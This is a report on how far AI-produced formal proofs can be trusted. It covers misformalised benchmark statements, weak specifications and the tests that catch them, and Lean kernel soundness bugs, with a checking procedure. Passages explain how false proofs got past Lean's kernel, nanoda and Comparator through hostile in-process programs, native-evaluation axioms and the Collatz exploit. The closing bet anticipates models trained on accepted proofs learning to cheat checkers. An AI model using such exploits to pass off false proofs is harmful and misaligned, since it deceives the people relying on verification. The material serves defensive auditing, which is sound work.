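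| The writer misjudged how Lean represents something | 103 (35%) | A bound on the growth of a group also had to hold at n = 0 |
| The source left a convention unstated | 23 (8%) | Ben Green meant one question only for sufficiently large numbers |
| The wording changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) | A draft of problem 918 had "equal to" where an early source has "at most" |
| The writer misjudged how Lean parses something | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket in problem 1054 |
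| The source was mathematically wrong | 1 (0.3%) | Problem 728 |

In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the informal text was accurate and explicit, so a careful comparison with the source could have caught the error. Catching the other 39 errors required someone who knew the subject. These figures don't give an error rate, because they count only the errors that somebody found, and the collection kept growing to its present 7,559 statements.

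The same paper reports how often statements were unfaithful in an audit of 100 from a fixed test set, mostly solved research problems and small test facts. The audit found 14, which the paper treats as a lower bound. Seven involved minor shifts that left the problem at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three weakened the claim. Only those three could lead someone to accept a proof of less than was intended.

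miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition-style problems, came out worse. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements for more than half of the problems. They counted simplifications as well as errors, so this is not the share of statements that were false or trivial. It does mean that a high score on the original set could overstate how well a system would do on the problems as people posed them.

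Informal problem sets need correcting too. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems written in ordinary language, and a program checks the final answers. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 others in June 2026. Formalising a problem can introduce new errors, but the informal version may already contain some.

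Errors can be much more common among statements that get proved than among all statements, because a weakened statement is usually easier to prove. Suppose that 3 in every 100 open problems have a weakened statement that a prover can settle, and that the prover solves 3% of the others. It will then produce about six accepted proofs per hundred problems, and about half of them will prove the wrong statement. The 3% solve rate is realistic for hard problems, since the best model solved 2 of 68 in the first benchmark run by Adamczewski and Bloom. The 3% rate of weakened statements is a guess based on one small audit of mostly easier material. Even so, the arithmetic supports the rule in Formal Conjectures that a person rechecks the statement after any result on an open problem.

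### Fixing the statement before the search

Someone who writes the statement after seeing the proof may be tempted to write whatever the proof establishes. Writing the statement first removes that temptation and gives critics time to find mistakes in it. In 2026, people used statements already in Formal Conjectures to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed, and a solution to the Hopf problem, which concerns the six-dimensional sphere.

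According to Firsching and colleagues, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalisation also uses the collection's statement, with only technical adjustments such as notation. The official prize problem offers four alternatives, and OpenAI proved two of them, both about a fluid with an outside force acting on it. However carefully people vetted the statement, a newspaper reader could still conclude that a fluid left to itself can break down in the same way, which the theorem does not establish.

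The research group Epoch AI and Bloom needed 68 statements for their benchmark. They took 50 from Formal Conjectures. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. Where Erdős's wording could be read in several ways, they chose the reading that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. This gives some protection against a statement that is easier than the problem Erdős meant.

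Adamczewski and Bloom report no errors in their own statements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is more cautious about the 18 new statements. They had passed an initial review, but the group said its members were "not Lean experts" and that it was looking for more reviewers. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), so a mistake in a statement could already have affected a claimed solution.

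### Where statements are easy to get right

Some users of proof assistants think worries about misformalised statements are exaggerated, because reading a statement of a few lines is much easier than checking a proof. This is fair for much of mathematics, especially when the statement involves only integers and simple operations on them.

The best evidence comes from 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which an AI agent stated in Lean. Human reviewers checked all 44 that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved and found no misformalised statements. Misformalised statements should be more common among resolved problems, so this is better evidence than a random sample of 44 would be. But even with none found in 44, the true rate of misformalisation could be as high as about 7%.

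Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, later ran other models on the same set and thinks at least some of the statements are probably wrong. According to SafeVerify, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, but when Adamczewski rechecked its submissions with Comparator, it rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had what he calls "an unusual defect".

The objection also holds for famous conjectures, whose statements many experts have read, but it is weaker for an obscure lemma in a preprint. Timothy Chow, replying to Rute, argued that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that such a lemma matches its Lean version, even with a cooperative author. He preferred to set that problem aside for now.

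This check is weakest where the library lacks the necessary definitions. In late 2025 Buzzard noted that Mathlib couldn't yet state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, because it defined neither quantity. Someone who writes the missing definitions can make mistakes that aren't visible in the final one-line statement. Formal Conjectures has 251 files of definitions and lemmas missing from Mathlib, and more than a third of its statements are test facts or basic properties that help show whether such definitions behave as expected.

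### WPA2, where the theorem was right and too narrow

A theorem can also express exactly what was intended and still omit something users rely on. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan, Anupam Datta, Ante Derek and John Mitchell published a formal proof, written by hand, that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side is really talking to the other.

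In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. An attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset a counter in the encryption. The encryption is safe only if no counter value repeats under the same key. After a reset, the attacker could decrypt some traffic without learning the key.

Vanhoef and Piessens said that their attack didn't contradict the proof, since the key stayed secret and both sides were who they claimed to be. The proof's model of the handshake ended with agreement on a key and didn't cover when a device should install it. Unfolding every definition would have confirmed that the theorem used "secret" in the usual sense, but wouldn't have exposed this gap. Finding it required writing down the property that users needed, that nobody else can read their traffic, and trying to derive it from the theorem.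 The derivation would have failed because the theorem doesn't cover the packet counter.

In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a machine-assisted analysis of WPA2 that included key installation and the counters. They proved that the repaired protocol resists this kind of attack.

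## Testing a specification too large to judge by reading

Most theorems take only a few lines to state, but a software specification is often much longer. Even the very small checker that Appel, Michael and their colleagues built had 1,865 lines of specification. Several groups have measured how well people read specifications carefully, and people did badly even with short ones.

### How well people judge formal rules

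In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested 62 people on signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must be true at which times. Participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag and a rule restricting the blue team's plans. They had to say whether blue would win under every plan that obeyed the rule, would lose under at least one, or had no plan that could obey it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

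Participants usually judged the valid rules correctly, but they misjudged most of the rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they had found one winning plan, whereas checking a safety rule requires looking for losing plans.

Only 13 of the 62 participants knew formal methods well. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but those 13 were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred the rules written out in English, though the English wording made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

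People with training do better, but still make too many mistakes to be relied on. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic, which builds rules from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two groups of students who had taken a course in it got 23% and 24% of their answers wrong when they put formulas into English, and researchers who had used the logic got 15% wrong. When writing formulas, both student groups got 47% wrong and the researchers got 28% wrong.

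The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without it, "if there is a request, an answer eventually follows" applies only to a request at the first moment, so a server could ignore all later ones. Readers often misunderstood "until". In this logic, "red until green" is false if green never comes, but 9 of the 11 students in the last round thought otherwise. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, again found mistakes even among experts.

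The best recent evidence concerns ordinary code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion a language model had written about the function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

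In this experiment, an assertion was "incorrect" if it rejected some right answers. A specification with that fault is a nuisance, but the proof of a correct program will fail and somebody will investigate. Specifications that accept wrong answers are more dangerous, and the evidence on them is thinner. The programmers' ratings of an assertion's completeness correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs it could catch.

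Kaufman and colleagues also added plain-English explanations, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to some assertions. Overall, the explanations made no difference to accuracy. Programmers whose explanation left out part of the assertion did worse than those with an exact one, and were more confident than those with none. Current models probably leave out less, but the experiment gives no reason to think that people would notice the remaining omissions. Favourable ratings are therefore weak evidence that a specification is right. *SpecSyn* (2026), for example, had 17 trained students score specifications out of five, which measures how good a specification looks.

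### Requests that never arrive

Suppose a server has to satisfy the rule "every request is eventually answered", written in temporal logic as "always (if request, then eventually answered)". An engineer builds a model of the server and its clients and runs a model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach. It reports that the rule holds. But the engineer forgot to let the clients send anything, so "request" is false in every state. In logic, "if request, then ..." is true whenever there is no request, so the check would pass for any server, even one that cannot answer.

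A vacuity check finds this by testing whether each part of the rule affects the verdict:

1. The check replaces "eventually answered" with something that is never true. The rule becomes "always (if request, then false)", which amounts to "no request ever occurs".
2. The model checker runs on the new rule and reports that it holds too. The new rule doesn't mention answers, so the original verdict cannot have depended on whether the server gives any.
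3. The engineer changes the model so that clients can send requests, and repeats the check. "No request ever occurs" now fails, and the model checker displays a run that contains a request.

The original rule now constrains the server for the first time. The server may well violate it, for instance by dropping a request that arrives while it is busy with another.

This mistake was common in hardware design. Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, reporting on experience at IBM, wrote that typically 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs of a new design. They added that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the design's surroundings.

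Ben-David was more cautious in a later paper with Copty and colleagues, *Vacuity in practice*, which notes that users do not regard every vacuity a tool finds as a problem. For example, a server might send answers continually, whether or not anyone asks. Then "request" makes no difference to the verdict, and a thorough check will flag the rule although the design may be fine. A condition that never comes true, as in the example with no requests, deserves more attention.

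A vacuity check is easy to pass. The repaired rule passes even if the model has only one client, so that two requests never compete. It also passes if the server replies "error" to every client.

### Changing the program, or changing the specification

Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes, usually to the program, and looks for the ones that go unnoticed. Suppose the tester alters a correct sort so that it drops repeated items. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the altered program still meets it, and the tester has found a gap. Some alterations don't change what the program does, and the tester has to discard those. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of the idea, in which AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified code, tries to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification.

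Real bugs test a specification better than invented ones. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. The experiments date from around the time of GPT-4, so that figure is probably out of date.

In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) test a specification by altering it. They take a program with an accepted proof and change one operator in its specification, such as "at most" to "less than". They discard any altered version that is vacuous or no stricter than the original, since the proof would certainly pass. Then they rerun the whole proof. If it still passes, the program obeys a stricter rule than the one people wrote, and a person examines the difference to decide whether the specification should allow it.

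A program that always returns the empty list satisfies the sorting specification with only the "in order" clause. It still passes when "no item is larger than the next" is changed to the stricter "every item is smaller than the next", which hints that something is wrong. A genuine sort would fail the stricter version on a list such as 2, 2, 3, so the hint would disappear. This happened in one of the experiments, where Goldweber and colleagues paired a faulty one-line specification of sorting with a correct sort and none of the 50 altered versions survived.

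### Ten mistakes in published verified systems

Goldweber and colleagues applied their tools to six published verified systems and found ten specification mistakes, with at least one in every system. The systems' developers confirmed all ten.

Five came from the simplest tool, which reads the specification without running a prover or a proof checker. It flags any function whose promised output doesn't depend on the input, or whose output is only partly specified. It would flag the empty-list sort. In an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, it helped find a specification that an encryption function could meet by returning a single zero byte for every message. The library's code appeared to be correct, but somebody could later break it and the proof would still pass.

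Altering the specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, exposed a similar gap. Code that always returned an error would have met the specification for two of the server's operations.

The hardest case was QBFT, a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them cheat. Its specification describes what a cheating computer can do, but it wrongly ruled out reusing signatures seen in certain messages. When Goldweber and colleagues removed this restriction, the safety proof failed. Two other mistakes let a computer send messages that seemed to carry honest participants' signatures, and the restriction had hidden the consequences. A reader who noticed only the restriction might have thought it harmless.

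The method also produces false alarms. Across all the experiments, 61 altered specifications survived, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them harmless. Of the 61, 36 came from small examples with known faults and 25 from published systems. All 13 false alarms were among those 25, so about half of the survivors from real code were false alarms. That rate is still tolerable if each survivor takes minutes or hours to investigate. Goldweber and colleagues confirmed the daisy-nfsd mistake in one to two hours, without being experts in the system.

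### Trying the specification on examples

A tester can also choose an input and an output and check whether the specification accepts the pair. For example, a sorting specification should reject the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500 because the 1 is missing, but a specification that only requires the output to be in order accepts it. The tests need to include wrong outputs, because a specification that accepts everything passes any test made up only of right answers. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 21 small proofs of this kind for ten faulty sorting specifications. Together the proofs exposed all ten faults, although two of the proofs exposed none.

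People don't have to invent every example. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, from the blog Proofs and Intuitions, tests specifications on large numbers of generated cases. This helped to find the 10% of specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code generation that were too weak. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) uses test cases from programming contests to score specifications that AI agents write.

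Examples also help people who know what they want but can't read the notation. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a user who wants a robot to pick up an object and then deliver it. The user accepts a run in which the robot does this and rejects one in which it does both at the same moment. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. The program then searches for a run on which the remaining candidates differ and shows it to the user to judge. This avoids the task that people did badly in the capture-the-flag study, but the user still has to judge each run correctly, and the candidates have to include a suitable formula.

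A specification can pass thousands of examples and still be wrong about a combination that none of them contains, such as a second request arriving while the queue is full.

### Translating it back into English

The simplest way to have an AI check a specification is to show it the requirement and the specification together and ask whether they agree. Amster and colleagues worried that a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to find sorting in the specification. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two models. One describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement, and the other compares that description with the requirement without seeing the specification. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The first model described the result as containing "all elements except the last one", and the second model identified the discrepancy.

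The test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. In about a third of the pairs, the specification had been reworded without changing its meaning, so that a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score is the average of how often a checker accepts faithful specifications and how often it flags faulty ones. Claimcheck scored 88% to 93%, depending on the language, and a single model that saw both texts scored 80% to 84%.

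Much of that advantage came from better instructions. When the single model received the same list of harmless rewordings and typical errors as claimcheck, it scored 83% to 89%. Most of the remaining gain came from fewer false alarms. For Lean, claimcheck missed more faulty specifications than the single model with the list, about 12% against 4%. Those misses matter more than the average to someone deciding whether to rely on a proof. With the strongest judge tested, a variant of claimcheck was no better than the single model with the list.

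All the specifications in this test were single theorems or short contracts. Amster and colleagues say their results don't cover texts too long to take in at one reading, which are the ones people most need help with.

### Specifications that language models write

Language models now write many specifications as well as the code. Amster and colleagues report that the vericoding benchmark's creators reviewed its specifications themselves and judged roughly one in ten too weak and another one in six a poor rendering of the original task.

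Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether models write faithful specifications when the code may be wrong. They gave three models 1,403 C programs, along with the contest problems the programs were meant to solve, and asked for specifications. For the 903 programs that were wrong, a faithful specification should have made verification fail. Each model wrote a specification that counted as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903. The true figure may be higher. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, and a third of the time the automatic test could not classify GPT-5.5's specification because it was too complicated or otherwise unsuitable.

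Depending on the model, 4% to 9% of the wrong programs passed verification. In more than half of those cases, the specification described what the faulty code did instead of what the problem required. For GPT-5.5, this was true in 27 of 33 cases.

A specification copied from faulty code can pass several of the tests above. It isn't vacuous, and it may fit the program so closely that any change to either makes the proof fail. The fault can be exposed only by comparing the specification with the original requirement, using examples taken from the problem or a blind translation back into English. But showing the model the code also helps. Wang and colleagues found that models given only the requirement and the function's outline rarely wrote specifications that the tool could verify. One way to keep this benefit without copying the code's faults is to settle what the result must satisfy before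 the model sees the code, then let it use the code only for the intermediate facts that the proof needs.

### A requirement that nobody wrote down

Suppose the server's rule has passed all these tests, but answers sometimes go to the wrong client. The rule mentions only "request" and "answered", and the model doesn't record which client sent each request.

The vacuity check finds nothing, because requests occur and the verdict depends on the answers. Altering the specification only rearranges its existing terms, and none of them refers to a client. Translating it back into English gives "every request is eventually answered", which matches the requirement word for word. An example with two clients would expose the problem, but somebody has to think to include a second client and record which answer each one received. Altering the program might also expose it, if one of the changes happened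 to swap two answers and the person reviewing the altered programs that still met the specification realised that the swap mattered.

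## Checking the proof checker

Even when a specification expresses exactly what people meant, the verdict is reliable only if the checker rejects invalid proofs. Every proof assistant's logic includes a statement called False, which by definition has no proof. A checker that accepts a proof of False therefore has a soundness bug, and producing such a proof is a standard way to demonstrate one.

### What a proof of False does

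If a proof checker accepts a proof of False, or of any other contradiction, every statement becomes provable. Suppose someone has proofs of both 0 = 1 and 0 ≠ 1, and wants to prove that a payroll program never overpays anyone. Since 0 = 1 is proved, so is "0 = 1, or the program never overpays anyone". But 0 ≠ 1 is also proved, which rules out the first half and leaves the second. The argument doesn't depend on what the program does, so the same steps also prove that it always overpays.

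Proofs that don't use the bug are unaffected. Once developers have fixed the kernel, users can quickly recheck their old proofs with the new version. Lean's official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check all of Mathlib, according to Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers for Lean.

False proofs do damage when nobody rechecks them, and whether anyone does depends on what they claim. Experts examine a disproof of a famous conjecture within hours, but a false step in a long proof that a program is secure may go unchecked because everyone expected the program to be secure.

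Some proofs of False bypass the kernel's logic. A Lean file can run its own programs while Lean compiles it. These programs share a process with the kernel, so a hostile one can tamper with the kernel's records. Rechecking the finished proof in a separate process defeats this attack. Other proofs of False rely on an extra axiom, which the user can find by listing the axioms the proof uses. Neither precaution catches proofs that exploit the most serious kernel bugs.

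### The records of Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

Isabelle has a small kernel, and its best-known failure came from definitions. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu analysed it in a 2015 paper on Isabelle's foundations. A user could introduce a true-or-false constant c without defining it, define a type T whose only members are "true" and c, and then define c as "T has more than one member". If c is true, T has one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions among constants but missed circles that pass through a type, which it now checks for as well.

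Rocq's developers keep a public list, under the system's old name, Coq, of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0 (2004). In one bug, since fixed, a fast evaluator inside the kernel confused values of any type with more than 256 basic forms. The list also includes unfixed bugs, one of which corrupts memory when Rocq evaluates badly typed terms. Users can obtain such terms only from unsafe tactics, so this bug belongs with the attacks that bypass the kernel's checks.

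*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel partly because of periodic news of bugs in Coq, and that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the life of Lean 3. For Lean 4, they rewrote almost everything except the kernel, which they extended for speed with features such as built-in arithmetic on large numbers. These additions introduced soundness bugs. The redesign also left Lean without independent checkers, since the old ones no longer worked.

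In January 2026, Hanson reported a false proof that got past both the kernel and SafeVerify, the unofficial comparison tool (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*). In July, Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting this bug requires a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

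Bug counts are not a fair way to rank the three systems, because the systems have existed for different lengths of time and their kernels include different components. Rocq's fast evaluator is part of its kernel, so an error there is a kernel bug. The same error would not count as a kernel bug in Lean, which adds an axiom to any theorem that relies on running compiled code, or in Isabelle, which marks such a theorem as depending on an outside "oracle".

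### Seventy-two hours of searching for False

In March 2026 Stérin had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 look for soundness bugs in several checkers under roughly similar conditions. He gave it tips from experts and let it search for about 72 hours. The targets included Rocq, Lean's official kernel, and two independent Lean kernels: nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean itself.

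| Checker | Proofs of False found |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean, official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

Stérin cautioned that the tips for Rocq were better than those for Lean, which partly explains why the model found seven ways to prove False in Rocq and none in Lean. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the tips. The Rocq result is still informative by itself, because Rocq has had decades of expert attention and the model, which is no longer among the strongest, found all seven in three days.

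The experiment found no bugs in Lean's official kernel, but that result is weaker evidence because the experiment very probably missed at least one. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that a bug fixed in August was already present in version 4.28.0, released in early 2026.

The same month, de Moura claimed that every bug had been caught by at least one independent kernel, a claim that events would test that summer. If it continued to hold, users could tolerate bugs in any single kernel as long as they ran enough kernels.

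### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda. De Moura's account of what went wrong, excerpted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describes two unrelated flaws.

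The flaw in Lean's kernel involved the way users define new types of data. A family tree, for example, is a person together with a list of smaller family trees, so the type being defined appears inside another type, "list". The kernel makes a private copy of "list" specialised to family trees and checks that copy. A container type can also take a parameter that none of its contents use, and the copy leaves that parameter out. Because the kernel checked only the copy, it never examined what the user had supplied for that parameter.

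A definition in Kumar's file contained a malformed expression that read a field from the wrong type of record. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error, so the file included a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

Lean's kernel never checked the expression. The old version of nanoda did, but accepted it because it didn't verify the name of a record's type when an expression read a field from that record. Jeremy Chen had already reported the flaw in nanoda, and Bailey's project had a fix a week before anyone reported the flaw in Lean.

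On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The Lean developers pushed a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reviewed it and suggested improvements, and new releases followed.

It is unclear how the proof came to exploit both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available. Kumar also had a commercial reason to publicise the result. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post, the result was part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle, a competing checker that he helped write and that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The post also notes that everyone who reviewed the Collatz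 file, including Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the kernel bug could be exploited even through Comparator, the tool that compares a submission with a trusted statement. Adding nanoda as a check would have helped only users who had updated it within the previous week. Adding lean4lean wouldn't have helped with this bug, because Carneiro had ported the relevant code, including the mistake, from the official kernel.

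### When nanoda made the same mistake

The Collatz case needed two different bugs. Three weeks later, Lean's developers repaired a bug for which one was enough.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it can't allow data to be extracted from a proof. If one proof of a proposition contained the number 0 and another contained 1, extracting the numbers would make 0 equal 1. So before the kernel lets an expression read a field from a record, it checks whether the record is a proof. In some contrived cases, the kernel couldn't fully work out the record's type. It should have rejected the expression, but it treated the record as if it were not a proof and allowed the extraction. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) adds that nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False. The developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the bug.

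Lean's release notes from late July to late August list five flaws in Lean's own code that could let a false proof pass even when a separate process checked it. The list in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) separates these flaws from bugs that don't affect Comparator's users.

| Fixed in 2026 | What the official kernel failed to check | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Parameters that drop out of the private copy | Current version rejects, older one accepted | Same flaw |
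| 10 August | Whether a type with an unusual level expression might be a proposition | Rejects | Not reported |
| 21 August | Whether a remembered comparison would still succeed by itself | Rejects | Not reported |
| 21 August | Whether a record was a proof, when its type was unclear | Accepted | Believed to reject |
| 21 August | Whether a count of references to an object had overflowed | Not affected | Not reported |

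According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find all three of the flaws fixed on 21 August, and he reported them. The last one was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and exploiting it required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. lean4lean is a Lean program and uses the same runtime, so its agreement with the official kernel would have given little assurance against that flaw.

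De Moura's claim is consistent with this record, but only just. For each of the five flaws, at least one independent kernel rejects the false proof, lacks the flaw, or probably lacks it. But the claim is about all the kernels together, and a user runs only one or two. In July, an up-to-date nanoda helped, while lean4lean had the flaw. In August, lean4lean helped, but the official kernel and nanoda, the only two kernels Comparator can run, both accepted the false proof.

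The claim also rests on a record of bugs that somebody caught. People usually learn that a kernel is wrong because another kernel, or a person, disagrees with it. A bug that all the kernels share would produce no disagreement, so the record can't show how many such bugs there are.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a "proof" short enough to fit in a screenshot, next to the blue check marks that Lean's editor uses to mark accepted theorems. The company's researchers came across the trick behind it while using GPT-5.6 to test a method for reviewing code.

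Lean can find out what a function returns by working through its logical definition or by compiling and running it, which is called native evaluation and is much faster. The two methods should agree, but they didn't for a function that extracts part of a text. When the requested part started far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original because it didn't check the position properly. By using both methods in one proof, researchers could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation both follow from that contradiction.

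The kernel correctly checked that the theorem follows from the axioms, but one of those axioms was false. The kernel has no compiler and can't confirm what compiled code returns, so a proof that uses native evaluation adds the result as an axiom. Listing the axioms shows this extra one beside the usual three. Comparator would have rejected the proof if the user had permitted only those three.

The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. Every stable version up to 4.33.1 had the flaw.

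Refusing every proof that relies on native evaluation would rule out proofs that use Lean's `bv_decide` tactic. This tactic proves facts about fixed-width machine numbers, and those facts come up constantly when people verify software. The Lean manual describes specific uses like this as generally trustworthy, since the code is fixed and people have vetted it. It warns against general use, where the user has to trust every function with a separate compiled version. For a proof from an unknown source, refusing the extra axiom is the better default.

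### How much belongs in the kernel

The Collatz bug was in code for defining data types, and Isabelle's kernel has no such code. The case prompted Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, to write *Why is it all in the kernel* on his blog, Machine Logic. He begins by saying he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find another tomorrow. He complains that systems like Lean build into the kernel what they could construct outside it.

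When an Isabelle user defines a data type for family trees, ordinary code outside the kernel builds the type from simpler sets and functions. That code then proves, step by step through the kernel, all the properties family trees should have. A bug in the code, like a faulty tactic, can't produce a false theorem. HOL Light, a close relative of Isabelle, keeps so much code outside its kernel that the kernel is only about 500 lines long.

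Lean's record partly supports Paulson. Three of the five flaws in the table involve nested data types, record fields or the rules for recursion that the kernel generates for each new type. HOL Light's kernel has none of these built in.

The main argument on the other side is about size and speed. Lean stores its proofs, and a proof that spelled out every step of a long calculation could be enormous. If the kernel can do the calculation itself, the proof needs to contain only the starting point and the result. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was bulky even with this help. Lean is also a programming language, and its users want the functions in their theorems to run as programs.

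Stored proofs also make possible the competing kernels that de Moura's claim relies on. Simplicity doesn't guarantee soundness. Isabelle's small kernel accepted the circular definition, and people have found soundness bugs in checkers for Metamath, where checking a proof is little more than substituting symbols.

Breitner's lean-inductive-models may offer a way to have both. It translates Lean's data types into simpler ones after the user defines them, so a checker can validate the translation without relying on the complicated rules. It catches both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the flaw in remembered comparisons. In the Arena, where it appears as "ind-models", it takes only 7% longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib. If that holds up, speed is a weak reason to trust the kernel's own handling of data types, though it is still a good reason to trust built-in arithmetic.

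### A procedure for now

For a Lean proof from an AI system or a stranger, once somebody has settled the statement, a careful user could do the following.

1. *Update first.* Use Lean 4.34.0 or later and the latest nanoda. The false proofs described above can pass older versions.
2. *Keep the submission away from the statement.* Put the trusted statement in its own file, with trusted imports, and don't compile the submission beforehand. A hostile file can alter the statement while it compiles.
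3. *Run Comparator with nanoda switched on.* The example configuration in Lean's *Comparator* leaves it off.
4. *Permit only the three standard axioms.*
5. *Run the exported proof through further kernels* that share as little code as possible with the first two.
6. *Keep the exported file,* and check it again whenever developers announce a soundness fix.

Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the submission's programs can access, and does the rest of its checking outside the sandbox on an exported copy of the proof. Henrik Böving wrote the tool for Lean's developers. *Does anyone use Comparator* (Rute, December 2025) urged people to try it but called it a beta version at best.

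Some challenges ask the solver to fill in a blank, for instance to say whether a conjecture is true or false. A solver could fill the blank with the conjecture itself and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself, and Comparator would accept that. For these challenges, a person or another program also has to check what the solver put in the blank.

The Arena helps with choosing kernels for the fifth step. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some variants of the same program, written in languages as different as Rust, Haskell and COBOL. It tests them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected every invalid proof, but nine entries accepted at least one.

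Many of the tests come from bugs that developers have already fixed, so a perfect score doesn't rule out new ones. Checkers written in different languages can also make the same mistakes. Six entries, from four projects, accepted the same invalid proof about the rules for recursion.

The Lean Language Reference reserves Comparator for high-risk cases, but even for an everyday proof, skipping these steps saves very little if the proof is AI-written and someone will rely on it without reading it. Apart from settling the statement, most of the work is computer time, which means minutes or hours for all but the largest proofs.

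People disagree about whether a false proof could pass all of these checks and also fool experts. The September post on soundness bugs announces a $256 bet between its authors, who sign as Max and Thomas. Max bets that within a year an AI-written proof of something significant will pass Comparator, be wrong, and survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. He expects that rewarding models for accepted proofs will teach them to cheat. Thomas, who reviews Lean code professionally, also expects more bugs but thinks exploits break easily. For instance, when somebody wrote out the bad definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code, Lean rejected it immediately. He worries about volume, because a small trick is much harder to find in a hundred million lines.

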